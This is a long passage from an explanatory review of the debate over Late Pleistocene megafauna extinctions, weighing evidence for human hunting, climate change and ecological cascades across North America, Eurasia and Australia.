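Blood residue on a tool also can't prove that the tool killed the animal. *Paleoamerican exploitation of extinct megafauna revealed through immunological blood residue* reports blood proteins from elephant relatives on four Clovis tools from the Carolinas. Among the tools with blood from large animals, some had wear from use as projectiles and some from butchery or scraping hides. A point with both mammoth blood and impact damage may have killed a mammoth, or it may have been used to kill a deer and later to butcher a mammoth that was already dead.

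The Manis site in Washington State offers better evidence of a kill, though it is older than Clovis. In *Late Pleistocene osseous projectile point from the Manis site, Washington*, Waters, Newell and colleagues (2023) identified bone fragments lodged in a mastodon's rib as the tip of a bone weapon and dated the hunt to 13,900 years ago. If they are right, people in North America could already attack such animals by then, but one mastodon is little evidence of how often they did.

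Scavenging could produce part of Potter's pattern. A mammoth carcass can feed people for much longer than a rabbit carcass, which disappears within days, so scavengers would also eat more from giants than the animals' numbers would suggest. But it is harder to see how people could get more than 80% of their meat this way. Long-lived animals rarely die except in droughts and hard winters, so a band could not count on finding the next carcass in time. If Potter's figures are roughly right, some regular hunting is the more likely explanation.

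Eren goes further and concludes that there is "no definitive scientific evidence for a human role" in the loss of North America's elephant relatives. The equifinality argument does not support a conclusion that broad. If nobody can distinguish a kill from a scavenged carcass, the 15 sites are as compatible with 15 kills as with none. Other evidence for a human role, such as the timing of the losses, does not depend on how those animals died.

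### The diet of the Anzick child's mother

The chemistry of human bones gives evidence of diet that does not depend on which animal bones survive. The Anzick child, a boy about 18 months old, died in Montana about 12,800 years ago, and his people buried him with more than 100 stone and antler tools. Of the three people known from the Clovis period, he is the only one whose bone collagen has yielded usable measurements of diet. In *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet*, Chatters, Potter and colleagues (2024) used those measurements to estimate what his mother ate.

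The method relies on heavier and lighter forms, or isotopes, of nitrogen and carbon. Animals retain a higher proportion of heavy nitrogen than their food contains, so the level rises by about 3.8 parts per thousand with each step up the food chain. Carbon isotopes vary with the plants at the bottom of the chain and help to distinguish one plant-eater from another. A nursing baby is in effect feeding on his mother, which raises his nitrogen value 3 parts per thousand above hers. Chatters and colleagues assumed that milk made up two-thirds of the boy's diet, so they subtracted 2 from his value of 9.3 to get 7.3 for his mother, then another 3.8 to get 3.5 for her food. They corrected the carbon values in the same way.

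They then compared the result with the bones of animals from the region. Mammoths unusually combined high nitrogen values with low carbon values, and no other prey in the sample could have moved the mother's values in the same direction. The team used a statistical model to find the mixtures of prey that best matched hers. With only large plant-eaters in the model, mammoth supplied an average of 39% of her protein. When the team added small mammals, mammoth supplied 35% and all the small mammals together 4%. A simpler model with four sources gave 35% mammoth, 35% elk, 21% bison or camel and 10% horse. Of the meat-eaters in the comparison, the scimitar-toothed cat, which probably specialised in young mammoths, had the values closest to hers.

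These percentages are less certain than they look. The mammoth values come from two animals. The small mammals lived thousands of years later, so the team had to adjust the values for those species. The model also assumes that every food it includes contributed something, and it leaves out fish and birds. Even at face value, the estimate for mammoth is about half of its 73% share at Clovis sites. The difference could be because the boy lived near the end of the Clovis period, when mammoths may have been scarcer, or because bone counts exaggerate how much mammoth meat people ate.

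Meltzer told The New York Times (2024) that the paper by Chatters and colleagues moved too quickly from "a single data point in Montana" to a human role in extinctions across the hemisphere. Surovell thought the result confirmed a pattern archaeologists had long recognised. Chatters and colleagues suggested that hunting may have contributed to the extinctions, but they did not treat one person's diet as direct evidence of the cause.

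Eren's team have since proposed that the mother's high nitrogen came from maggots. Maggots that feed on rotting meat can have very high nitrogen values, and some human groups have eaten them. They also argue that people cannot digest as much protein as the isotope result implies. Potter and colleagues describe a diet of fat as well as meat, which would make that limit less of a problem because fat supplies energy without protein.

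The maggot proposal is a fair challenge because the 2024 models did not include maggots. It would have to account for the mother's carbon as well as her nitrogen, which researchers could test by raising maggots on different kinds of meat and measuring both. Maggots from a mammoth carcass would still mean that people had used a mammoth. Mammoth meat has the same isotopes whether people killed the animal or found it dead, so this method can help to settle what she ate but not how the animal died.

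### Australia's missing kill sites

Only a few North American sites have secure evidence that people used any of the extinct large mammals. Wolfe and Broughton (2020), in *A foraging theory perspective on the associational critique*, call this scarcity the most widely cited empirical objection to the overkill hypothesis. Some researchers attribute the scarcity to poor preservation and limited sampling.

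The problem is worse in Australia, where archaeologists have found no undisputed site where people killed one of the extinct large animals. At Cuddie Springs in New South Wales, stone tools lie in the same layers as the bones of extinct animals, but critics suspect that water or later disturbance mixed the two. Burnt eggshells of the giant bird *Genyornis* may be the remains of human meals, though some researchers dispute this. If people did take the eggs, they could have reduced the bird's numbers without leaving any kill sites.

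The more kill sites archaeologists should expect to find, the more their absence counts against hunting. Suppose that hunting in Australia would have left 15 recognisable sites if it had happened as recently as Clovis. If one in five survived the extra 30,000 years or so, archaeologists should expect three, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%, so the absence would be strong evidence against hunting on that scale. If one in thirty survived, the chance of finding none would be about 61%, and the absence would be weak evidence.

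Australia is probably closer to the second case. Well-dated fossil sites are scarce there, and the early hunters did not make the kind of distinctive stone spear points that make Clovis sites easy to notice. Wooden spears would have rotted long ago. New Zealand's moas died out far more recently, and archaeologists have found many places where people butchered them. The lack of Australian kill sites is therefore weak evidence that people left the animals alone, but without such sites the case for hunting depends on timing.

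### From a kill to an extinction

A stone tip lodged in a partly healed mammoth bone would prove that someone had attacked the animal while it was alive. Archaeologists would need many such finds, or a reliable record of the animals' ages at death, to show that hunting was routine. Animals that die naturally are mostly very young or very old, so scavenging would be a poor explanation for the remains of healthy adults at many sites. However, hunters who mostly killed calves could leave a pattern much like natural deaths.

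Overkill is a claim about the rate of killing, so even proof of routine hunting would not establish it. In the earlier example of a slow-breeding species, hunters killed 2,000 animals a year, or about 188,000 in total, before the last animal died. Fifteen sites would preserve one in 12,500 of those kills, and nobody could tell from them whether the hunters had killed that many animals or a tenth as many. Archaeologists would also need to know how many people and animals there were and how fast the animals bred.

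The animals that people ate also do not match the animals that died out. The Anzick child's mother seems to have eaten a good deal of elk and probably bison, both of which survive. Horse contributed no more than about 10% of her protein, yet horses disappeared from the Americas. Chatters and colleagues suggest that horses and camels were already declining by her time and may have vanished from the region.

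## Climate change as a cause, alone and combined with human pressure

Climate, the main possible cause other than hunting, may have reduced the number of horses and camels in Montana. The cold peaked between about 26,500 and 19,000 years ago, during the Last Glacial Maximum. The north warmed abruptly about 14,700 years ago, then turned cold again from 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, during the Younger Dryas. It then warmed into the Holocene.

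### How a change in climate can end a species

Climate change harms large plant-eaters mostly by changing the plants. As good habitat shrinks, and often breaks into separate patches, it supports fewer animals. Large animals suffer most because each one needs a lot of space. A valley that holds a thousand deer might hold only thirty mammoths, and an epidemic, a winter of deep snow or a run of male calves can wipe out a group that small. Small groups also inbreed and lose genetic diversity, which tends to make the animals less fertile and shrink the group further. *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample* calls this process genomic erosion.

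Suppose a species' range breaks into ten patches, and the animals in each have a 50% chance of dying out in any thousand years. As long as animals can walk between patches, they soon refill an empty one. If they cannot, each patch has about one chance in a thousand of still having animals after 10,000 years, and the species has about a 1% chance of surviving anywhere. But after only 2,000 years of isolation, two or three patches would probably still have animals. If the climate then reversed and the patches rejoined, the survivors could restock the whole range.

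### The woolly mammoth

Woolly mammoths lived on the steppe-tundra, a cold, dry landscape of grasses, herbs and low willows that stretched from western Europe through Siberia into North America. *Functional Architecture of Deleterious Genetic Variants in the Genome* describes an earlier decline in their numbers, which one study dates to about 285,000 years ago and another to the last warm period, 130,000 to 116,000 years ago. The population recovered. If the later date is right, mammoths had already survived a decline caused by a warm climate.

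The best evidence that habitat loss caused the final decline comes from DNA in Arctic sediment. In *Late Quaternary dynamics of Arctic biota from ancient environmental genomics*, Wang, Pedersen and colleagues (2021) identified plants and animals in 535 samples from 74 sites, covering the past 50,000 years. They tested how well climate, vegetation and human presence predicted where each animal's DNA turned up. Animals were scarcer where there was more rain and snow and more wetland plants. Deep snow buries winter grazing, and soggy ground is harder for large grazers to use than firm steppe. The steppe-tundra lasted longest in north-central Siberia, where the team found mammoth DNA as young as 3,900 years, though Miller and Simpson disputed the team's late mammoth dates. In the Yukon, woody shrubs replaced the steppe-tundra between 13,500 and 10,000 years ago, according to *Collapse of the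 mammoth-steppe in central Yukon*.

Wang's team found almost no relation between human presence and where mammoths lived, and they call overkill "highly improbable" as the cause of the Arctic extinctions. This result is weakened by the team's estimate of human presence, which was based on climate rather than a direct record of where people lived. They used 6,497 dated traces of people to work out which climates suited humans, then mapped those climates, deliberately erring on the side of too much human presence. Showing people where there were none blurs the difference between places with hunters and places without. The team also note that people and mammoths may have shared northern Eurasia for at least 20,000 years, which would rule out blitzkrieg there but is compatible with slow overkill.

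The match between the late survival of steppe and that of mammoths also depends on the disputed dates. Wang's team looked for displaced DNA on modern surfaces, in nearby rivers and lakes, and in the layers around their samples, and found none. But Seeber and colleagues later found abundant mammoth DNA in recent Siberian lake mud, so displacement happens in some places.

Range models can also test whether climate change caused an extinction. Researchers work out which climates a species lived in from its fossils, then map where those climates existed at other times. Svenning and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Fordham's team that estimated a severe loss of suitable land for the woolly mammoth, but they object that such a model cannot distinguish the climates a species needed from the climates where people left it alone. If hunters had already cleared mammoths from milder country, most fossils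 would come from cold places, and the model would treat cold as a requirement. Mammoths did occasionally live in Spain and north-eastern China. In range models for many other extinct species, suitable land was stable, growing or still extensive when they vanished.

Rising seas then created a natural experiment by cutting off mammoths on two islands, St Paul in the Bering Sea about 14,000 years ago and Wrangel, north of Siberia, by 10,000 years ago. The Wrangel mammoths survived for roughly another 6,000 years. *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* compares the genome of one of the last of them with that of a mainland mammoth from 45,000 years ago. A genome's diversity can be used to estimate effective population, the number of breeding animals in an idealised population with the same diversity. The two genomes imply an effective population of about 13,000 for the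 mainland and about 300 for Wrangel.

Theory predicts that harmful mutations build up in such a small population, and the Wrangel genome had an excess of them. Yet the population did not decline steadily. *Mitogenome evolution in the last surviving woolly mammoth population* describes earlier work that found genetic diversity dropped sharply when the island was cut off, then held steady or rose slightly. If a mammoth generation was about 30 years, the population survived for about 200 generations in a warm climate.

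A few hundred breeding mammoths could last for thousands of years in the Holocene without hunters, as they did on Wrangel Island. The youngest mainland bones are about 10,700 years old in Eurasia and 13,800 in Alaska, which suggests that mammoths with far more room died out much earlier where people lived. But if the 3,900-year-old DNA from Siberia is in its original place, mainland mammoths lasted about as long as those on Wrangel, and the comparison is weak evidence about hunting. Nobody has established what killed the last mammoths on Wrangel or the mainland.

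### North America and the Younger Dryas

The strongest case for climate as a cause in North America is *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, by Mathew Stewart and two colleagues. They made rough estimates of animal numbers from 521 radiocarbon dates from large animals and of human numbers from 938 dates from archaeological sites, and used oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice to track temperature.

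Each radiocarbon date covers a range of possible years, often several centuries. Earlier studies added up the probability curves for all the dates and treated the total as a population graph, which mixes real change with uncertainty about the dates. Stewart's team instead generated many possible histories that fitted the dates, ran the same regression on each and combined the results.

Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, the number of dated animals rose and fell with temperature and had no detectable relation to the number of dated human sites. This held in separate analyses of species and regions. The link with temperature also held over a longer period starting 20,000 years ago. Horses declined shortly before the Younger Dryas, mastodons, sabretooths and ground sloths around its start, and mammoths later in it.

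The team can explain the losses around the Great Lakes by changes in habitat. The region cooled by about 5°C, and within a century pine forest began to replace open spruce country, so mammoths lost their open ground and mastodons lost their spruce. Populations also fell in the American Southwest around the start of the Younger Dryas, but researchers disagree about whether or how the vegetation changed there.

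Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, judged that 114 of the 442 human dates in the main period did not come from archaeological remains. Many of these were among the oldest, so the original analysis placed people in North America too early and in too large numbers. Pelton's team also argued that the link between animal numbers and temperature might not be real. Older bones are more likely to have rotted away, so dated animals become scarcer further back in time, just as temperatures fall towards the Last Glacial Maximum. The two trends would therefore appear related even if temperature had no effect on animal numbers.

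In their reply to Pelton's team, Stewart and his colleagues removed the doubtful dates, restricted the analysis to 14,200 to 11,700 years ago and got the same result. More than half of that period falls within a stretch when the climate was cooling, so bone decay alone should not have produced the link. This is a good answer to the claim that the link is an illusion, but it does not address the shortage of human dates, which makes a weak effect of hunting hard to detect. The number of people is also an imperfect measure of hunting pressure, since overkill does not require many hunters.

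The result also depends on the method. In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel (2018) had compiled the same dates and added up their probability curves. They linked three declines to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change, with the cause varying by species and region.

Pelton's team still trust one feature of the bone record, the date when bone numbers begin to fall, because no known process destroys younger bones faster than older ones. They put this at about 13,000 years ago, which is within the Clovis period but only about a century before the Younger Dryas began. Stewart's team reply that bone decay could shift the apparent start of the decline, and that dating errors of centuries make it almost impossible to match the decline to either event.

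In eastern North America, the number of dung spores fell during a mild period before the Younger Dryas, while Stewart's bone counts were still rising. Bone decay can create a false rise in such counts, so the spores are probably the better guide to animal numbers. If so, large animals were already declining before the cold returned, though the cold may have killed the last of some species.

The Yukon evidence complicates both the climate and the human explanations for the loss of large animals. Svenning and colleagues cite a strong decline in large animals there between 21,000 and 14,500 years ago, before the steppe-tundra disappeared. But that decline also came before the earliest camps in Potter's sample from Alaska and the Yukon, which are about 14,000 years old.

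### Why earlier ice ages did not do the same

Large animals had survived many earlier changes of climate. For about a million years, long ice ages have alternated with warm periods in cycles of roughly 100,000 years, and Svenning and colleagues find that several earlier ice ages had larger ice sheets or more severe cooling than the most recent one. Abrupt swings in temperature also go back at least 1.5 million years. Elephants or their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, until the most recent ice age ended. Earlier climate changes did cause extinctions among European trees and Atlantic molluscs, but they did not affect large mammals disproportionately.

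Stewart's team answer that the Younger Dryas was an unusual combination of conditions. The contrast between summer and winter was near its peak, carbon dioxide was rising fast, and in some regions the vegetation changed in less than a century. Strong seasonal contrast shortens the time when plants are most nourishing, and extra carbon dioxide lowers their nitrogen content. Ruminants such as deer and moose could live on a narrower range of plants and make better use of a short growing season than mammoths or ground sloths could. This would explain why moose survived and mammoths did not.

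But rising carbon dioxide and strong summer sunlight also accompanied the ends of earlier ice ages, so only the speed and timing of the changes could be new. Diet does not explain every loss either. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) point out in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* that the shrub-ox, a ruminant, died out in the western United States although the plants it preferred still grow there. Mastodon tusks, which record growth, show that the animals matured at younger ages over their last thousand years. Underfed animals usually mature later, whereas earlier maturity would be expected if hunters were thinning the herds and leaving more food for the survivors.

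The Younger Dryas also cannot explain extinctions in Australia, which came at least 27,000 years earlier. Some researchers propose that those extinctions occurred when the continent, which had been drying for about 400,000 years, crossed a threshold. Sandom and colleagues reply that large animals in north-eastern Australia declined while the climate was stable, thousands of years after any detectable drying.

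The strongest remaining explanation is that climate was part of the cause, but this ice age ended differently because people were present. Mammoths had apparently recovered from an earlier decline, and hunters could have prevented another recovery by killing the survivors in their last patches of habitat.

### Tests across the whole world

In North America, hunters arrived close to the time of a major change in climate. Comparing continents can separate the effects of the two, because people reached different places at different times. Four large studies have made this comparison.

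Sandom's team counted 177 large mammal species that disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago and calculated the share lost in each of 229 regions, mostly countries or parts of countries. They compared these shares with how much each region's climate had changed since the Last Glacial Maximum and with its human history, which they divided into three categories: sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved; the parts of Eurasia within reach of earlier hominins; and places where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, chiefly Australia and the Americas. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its species, while Uruguay lost 78%. California lost 21 species although its climate changed relatively little.

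*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* examined mammal extinctions over 126,000 years. The team simulated the number of species using a global extinction rate that depended on human population size, temperature or neither, and measured how closely each simulation matched the record of 351 extinctions. Lemoine, Buitenwerf and Svenning (2023) tested how well human presence and migration predicted the severity of losses and their bias towards large species.

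Bergman and colleagues tested the argument about earlier ice ages with the genomes of living animals. They fitted a climate model to each species' population between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict the population over the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good for the first 25,000 of those years but became steadily worse, and the errors were by far the largest in the last 25,000. The animals were far more numerous in the previous warm period, even though it was much like the present one.

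| Study | What it predicts | Result with human predictors | Result with climate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandom and colleagues | Share of species lost in each region | 64% of the variation | 20% of the variation |
| *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* | Number of species over time | 96.0% accuracy (population size) | 63.6% accuracy (temperature), against 59.4% with a constant rate |
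| Lemoine and colleagues | Severity and size bias of losses | Better than every climate-only model | Worse than models with human factors |
| Bergman and colleagues | Population sizes of 139 living species | Best of 32 models | Generally the least accurate models |

The results all favour a human cause, but the studies measure human influence very crudely. Sandom's three categories leave out arrival dates, population sizes and hunting. They nearly match the continents, so any other factor that separates Africa, Eurasia and the rest of the world would predict the losses about as well.

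The 229 regions are also not independent cases. Texas and Oklahoma had much the same animals, and people reached both as part of the same migration. Sandom's team corrected for the similarity of neighbouring regions, but people settled the Americas only once. If Africa, Eurasia, Australia and the Americas count as four cases, human history predicts the lightest losses in Africa, the next lightest in Eurasia and the heaviest in Australia and the Americas. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 12.

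The 96% accuracy also calls for caution, because the baseline is 59%, the accuracy of a model with a constant extinction rate. Human numbers have mostly grown and extinctions have accelerated, while temperature has gone up and down, so almost any steeply rising curve would predict extinctions better than temperature does. The 351 species also include 80 that disappeared after 1500, and hardly anyone doubts that people were responsible for those extinctions.

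Bergman's team point out a problem in their own results, which is that the populations in the Americas began to shrink before the earliest known arrival of people. Either people arrived earlier than archaeologists think, or the cooling towards the Last Glacial Maximum started the decline. The team also measured climate only by average yearly temperature and rainfall, in time windows too long to show an episode as short as the Younger Dryas.

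The four studies also overlap. Svenning is an author of three, and Bergman's team took most of their arrival dates from the study of 351 extinctions. The studies are better treated as several analyses of one body of evidence than as separate confirmations.

On landmasses that no earlier hominin had reached, Svenning and colleagues find that well-dated extinctions always happened around the time *Homo sapiens* arrived or later, whether that arrival was more than 40,000 years ago in Australia or within the last thousand years in New Zealand. Each island that people settled separately adds a fairly independent case, which makes the timing harder to explain as coincidence. The finding covers only well-dated extinctions, and about a third of Australia's extinct large species have no dates at all. Even so, no proposed climate cause fits as many places, and people are the better explanation for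 the worldwide pattern.

### Hunting a population that climate has shrunk

Climate change and hunting can together cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. The slow-breeding population in the earlier example could withstand hunters who took 1,000 animals a year. Suppose a change in climate cuts the number of animals the land can support from 100,000 to 60,000. Without hunters, the population would settle at 60,000. But the most that hunters can sustainably take falls from 1,250 animals a year to 0.05 × 60,000 / 4, or 750. If they keep taking 1,000, they kill the last animal in about 155 years, even if they have not become more numerous or more skilled.

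If hunters instead take a fixed share of 2% a year, the population falls from 60,000 to 36,000 and stays there, because less land does not change how fast each animal breeds. Poorer food does slow breeding, and if hunger lowered the maximum growth rate from 5% to below 2%, the same hunting would eliminate the species however much land it had. A smaller range is therefore not enough to show that climate made hunting fatal. Researchers also need to know whether the animals bred more slowly and whether hunters kept up their catch as the animals became rare.

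Statistical studies have found little evidence of such a combined effect. In the study of 351 extinctions, a model combining climate and human population was no more accurate than one using human population alone. Sandom's team found a link between extinctions and temperature only in Eurasia, although they had expected climate and hunting to reinforce each other most where animals met humans for the first time. They suggest that cold affected Eurasian animals indirectly, by keeping earlier hominins out of the far north, which remained a refuge for large animals until *Homo sapiens* arrived. However, these tests would miss many real interactions. For example, a global average temperature cannot show that snow had confined mammoths to the same valleys as their hunters.

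Simulations that follow animals and people across a map are better suited to this. *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulates about 2,000 species of land mammal, including humans. The climate determines where each species can live, and the species prey on and compete with one another. In the simulation, the harsh climate of the Last Glacial Maximum created the conditions for the decline, and the spread of people with advanced culture then drove mammoths, mastodons, giant sloths and others to extinction.

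This account is more plausible than one with a single cause, but its view of climate's role does not fit well with the other studies. Venugopal's team emphasise the Last Glacial Maximum, Stewart's team the Younger Dryas some 6,000 years after it ended, and Wang's team the warm, wet conditions that followed. Different species may have suffered from different climates. But most of Australia's losses came before the Last Glacial Maximum, so it cannot have helped cause them. The most informative test would be to rerun the simulation without people, and then with people but a constant climate.

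### How researchers divide

Stewart also led *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, a systematic review of 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 82 (23%) attributed the extinctions mainly to people, another 82 (23%) to climate, and 71 (20%) to a combination. A third of the papers gave no main cause.

The favoured cause varies greatly by field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favoured people and 17% climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which studies the ice ages, 15% favoured people and 31% climate. Most archaeology papers (58%) named no main cause. These figures count papers, not experts, and the review found that a fairly small number of research groups shape much of the debate. Many papers also aimed only to date a site or describe an animal, so the lack of a named cause does not always indicate doubt.

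Researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to people, as do nearly all studies of islands, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly attribute them to climate. Papers on Australia and the Americas are split about evenly. Ecologists tend to compare continents, which makes human arrival stand out. Archaeologists and Quaternary scientists more often work on one region or species, where they can see the gaps in the record, and they have found errors in the fossil data behind some global studies. A wetter climate could have killed off the mammoths of one Siberian valley even if people were the main reason so many large species disappeared worldwide.

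Among papers that named a cause, the share favouring climate alone fell from 44% in 2010–2014 to 28% in recent years, while the share favouring a combination of climate and human pressure rose from 19% to 35%. The share favouring human pressure alone stayed at about 38%.

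## Ecological cascades: extinctions that nobody aimed at

Some animals may have died out because another species did. An ecological cascade is a chain of losses that starts when one species disappears or arrives, then spreads through the species that depend on it. Cascades could explain the loss of animals that people seem to have seldom eaten, such as horses, which contributed little to the diet of the Anzick child's mother.

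### Losing the largest plant-eaters

The ecologist Norman Owen-Smith proposed the best-known cascade. In *Pleistocene extinctions* (1987), he pointed out that several mammals and birds that were not obviously vulnerable to overhunting vanished along with the giants.

The argument starts from the megaherbivores of modern Africa. Predators other than people hardly ever kill an adult elephant or rhinoceros, so these animals multiply until food runs short, and at that density they change the vegetation. Elephants turn closed woodland and thicket into open, grassy savanna. White rhinoceroses and hippopotamuses crop tall grassland into lawns of short, more nutritious grass. If hunters remove these animals, trees and shrubs fill the clearings and the grass grows tall and coarse. Smaller plant-eaters then lose the patchy, nutritious vegetation they need, which makes it easier for people to wipe them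 out.

Owen-Smith suggested that the open woodlands and mixed grasslands of ice-age North America became more uniform forest and prairie in this way. The hypothesis would also explain why earlier ice ages ended without similar losses. The climate changed then too, but megaherbivores still kept the land open.

Some small grazers depend on larger ones. Thomson's gazelles in East Africa need high-quality grass, and zebras and wildebeest remove the coarse growth around it. Svenning and colleagues note that several small grassland gazelles disappeared from Africa and several pronghorns, some of them very small, from North America. Overkill alone would not predict these losses, because small animals usually breed fast. These gazelles and pronghorns are good candidates for co-extinction, in which one species dies out because another has gone. *Megafaunal extinctions* suggests that African savannas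 may resist such losses better than northern ecosystems, because varied terrain and erratic rainfall keep the vegetation patchy even without giant herbivores. But it also cites signs from South Africa's Hluhluwe Game Reserve that some African ecosystems are vulnerable.

The main difficulty for the cascade hypothesis is that it requires the largest animals to decline first, yet in Stewart's counts of dated North American bones, horses declined before mammoths. The hypothesis could still be right if mammoths had become too scarce to keep trees from spreading long before the last of them died. Lake mud is better evidence of that kind of scarcity than bones, which are a poor guide to it.

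### What happened first at an Indiana lake

A change in plants could have caused the decline of the large animals only if it came first. Comparing dates from different sites seldom settles the order, because each date may be wrong by centuries. Gill, Williams and colleagues (2009), in *Pleistocene Megafaunal Collapse, Novel Plant Communities, and Enhanced Fire Regimes*, avoided this problem by counting dung-fungus spores, pollen and charcoal in a single core of mud from Appleman Lake, Indiana. Deeper mud is older, so the order is clear even when the exact dates are uncertain.

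| Years ago | Change in the Appleman Lake core |
|---|---|
| 14,800 | Dung-fungus spores begin to decline |
| 14,100 | Charcoal reaches its first peak |
| 13,700 | Spores fall below 2% of the tree pollen count and stay there; ash and hophornbeam spread among the spruces |
| 11,900 | This mixture of trees, which has no modern equivalent, gives way to pine |

Spores below 2% mark the loss of large animals at other sites in North America and Madagascar. At Appleman Lake, the decline began about 1,100 years before the main change in vegetation, so habitat change did not start it. This counts against most climate explanations, which work through habitat. But the abrupt warming of 14,700 years ago came close to the start of the decline and could have harmed the animals in some other way. Butchered mammoth bones from south-eastern Wisconsin, dated to between 14,800 and 14,100 years ago, show that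 people were also nearby.

The core supports the first half of Owen-Smith's chain. Browsing animals tend to prefer broadleaved trees to conifers, and ash and hophornbeam spread once the browsers became scarce. Fires probably increased because plants that animals would have eaten were left to burn. Less securely dated cores from New York show a similar sequence of events. Baisas reports in *What prehistoric poop reveals about extinct giant animals* that woody plants and wildfires increased in Colombia after the large animals vanished. But warming also helped the broadleaved trees. Their pollen had already risen slightly at Appleman Lake about 15,000 years ago, before the spores declined.

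Evidence for the second half, in which smaller grazers starve, is weaker. If they died because trees spread, their dung should have kept the spore count up until then, but the count collapsed first. However, megaherbivores may have produced most of the dung, so the spore count may be a poor measure of smaller animals. The youngest bones of most North American megafauna are also 700 to 2,200 years younger than the collapse in spores, so the change in vegetation could still have wiped out populations that were already small.

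### Killing the predators

Elin Whitney-Smith proposed a cascade that starts with carnivores. In her "second-order predation" hypothesis, people arriving in the Americas kill predators to protect themselves and reduce competition for meat. Plant-eaters then multiply, because the human population grows too slowly to hunt as many of them as the predators did. The growing herds strip the vegetation and then starve.

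Reindeer on St Paul Island, which had no large predators, went through such a boom and crash. People released 25 of them there in 1911. The herd passed 2,000 in 1938, overgrazed the lichen it depended on in winter, and was down to eight animals by 1950.

In *Theory Building with System Dynamics* (2003), Whitney-Smith tested the idea with a series of computer models. In the simplest, people who hunt only plant-eaters reduce them to 63% of their original number and predators to 59%, and nothing dies out. When people also kill predators, a 1.5% fall in predator numbers sets off repeated booms and crashes among the plant-eaters.

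More detailed versions of the model divide the plant-eaters by diet. In these models, each group of 40 people kills at most about one 45 kg carnivore a year. With fewer carnivores, browsers and mixed feeders multiply, destroy most of the trees and die out. Ruminant grazers such as bison then outcompete grazers that get less from poor forage, such as horses. This result matches the survival of bison and the loss of horses in North America, which simple overkill does not obviously predict.

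But the models are a weak test of overkill. The simulated people become scarcer along with their prey, whereas hunters with a varied diet would not. The simulated ecosystems also start in equilibrium and are very fragile. Real predator numbers vary by far more than 1.5% because of disease and hard winters, and North America's large animals had lived with such variation for a very long time.

Second-order predation also conflicts with Owen-Smith's observation that adult megaherbivores have almost no predators. If that was true of mammoths, killing sabretooths would have done little for them except let more calves survive. Nor has anyone found good evidence of a population boom. Mastodons were maturing earlier in their last thousand years, which suggests they had plenty to eat.

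### Fire at Rancho La Brea

At Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, natural asphalt trapped large animals for more than 50,000 years and preserved the collagen in their bones. O'Keefe, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Pre–Younger Dryas megafaunal extirpation at Rancho La Brea*, dated 172 animals from the end of that period, including sabretooths, dire wolves, American lions, horses, ancient bison, camels and ground sloths. These seven species had all disappeared from the area by about 12,900 years ago, just before the Younger Dryas. Coyotes kept getting stuck for thousands of years afterward, so the asphalt was still working as a trap.

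The team compared these dates with the sediment record from Lake Elsinore, about 100 km away. The region warmed by 5.6°C between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, and the lake became saltier as it dried. About 13,200 years ago, the amount of charcoal settling in the lake suddenly rose 30-fold and stayed high for about 300 years. Junipers and oaks declined, and fire-tolerant shrubs and grasses replaced them.

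The best evidence that people lit the fires is that earlier droughts had not produced anything similar. The burst of charcoal was the largest in a 33,000-year record, and it came as the number of dated human sites across North America began to rise steeply. The team also tested whether each measurement predicted later values of the others, in steps of about 43 years. Growth in human numbers predicted fewer plant-eaters and, most strongly, more charcoal. People may have increased fires both by lighting them and by killing the animals that ate the fuel. Warming and drying also predicted more charcoal.

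But the oldest firm evidence of humans in California, a partial skeleton from Santa Rosa Island, dates from about 12,890 years ago, some three centuries after the fires began. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that most deposits of the right age are deeply buried or under water. They therefore estimate human numbers for the whole continent, but Pelton's team consider such estimates unreliable for this period. A rise in human numbers elsewhere could also have coincided with the California fires without causing them.

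The link between fire and the animals' disappearance is also less certain than the link between people and fire. The team think fire affected the animals too quickly for 43-year steps to capture, so the evidence for this link is that the two events coincided. Plant-eaters had been declining steadily since about 14,100 years ago, nine centuries before the great fires. Fire may have removed the last of them, but something else started the decline.

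La Brea is also a useful test of the other cascades. Camels and ground sloths, both of which Svenning and colleagues class as megaherbivores, disappeared several centuries before horses and bison. Owen-Smith's hypothesis predicts this order, but the land became more open instead of more wooded, probably because it was drying. The record fits second-order predation even less well, because it shows no early loss of predators followed by a boom in prey. Plant-eaters declined while the number of trapped carnivores went up and down. That number is an uncertain measure of how many carnivores there were, since hungry predators may have visited trapped prey more often, but this would not hide a boom among plant-eaters.

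### Introduced animals and diseases

People can also start a cascade by bringing another species with them. Dingoes reached Australia roughly 3,500 years ago, competed with the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil for prey, and could kill native-hens. The best evidence that dingoes contributed to the extinction of these three species on the mainland is that all three survived on Tasmania, which the sea had already cut off. But the mainland's new technology and human population growth didn't reach Tasmania either, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of dingoes from those of people. Dingoes cannot have contributed to the loss of Australia's giant marsupials, which had died out tens of thousands of years earlier.

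Disease could spread further and faster than either people or their animals. In 1997, Ross MacPhee and Preston Marx proposed that people or the animals travelling with them carried a lethal infection to species with no resistance. Something like this happened on a small scale on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Black rats came ashore from ships around 1899, and the island's two native rat species vanished within about a decade. Researchers later found a blood parasite in museum specimens of one native species collected after the black rats arrived, but in none collected before.

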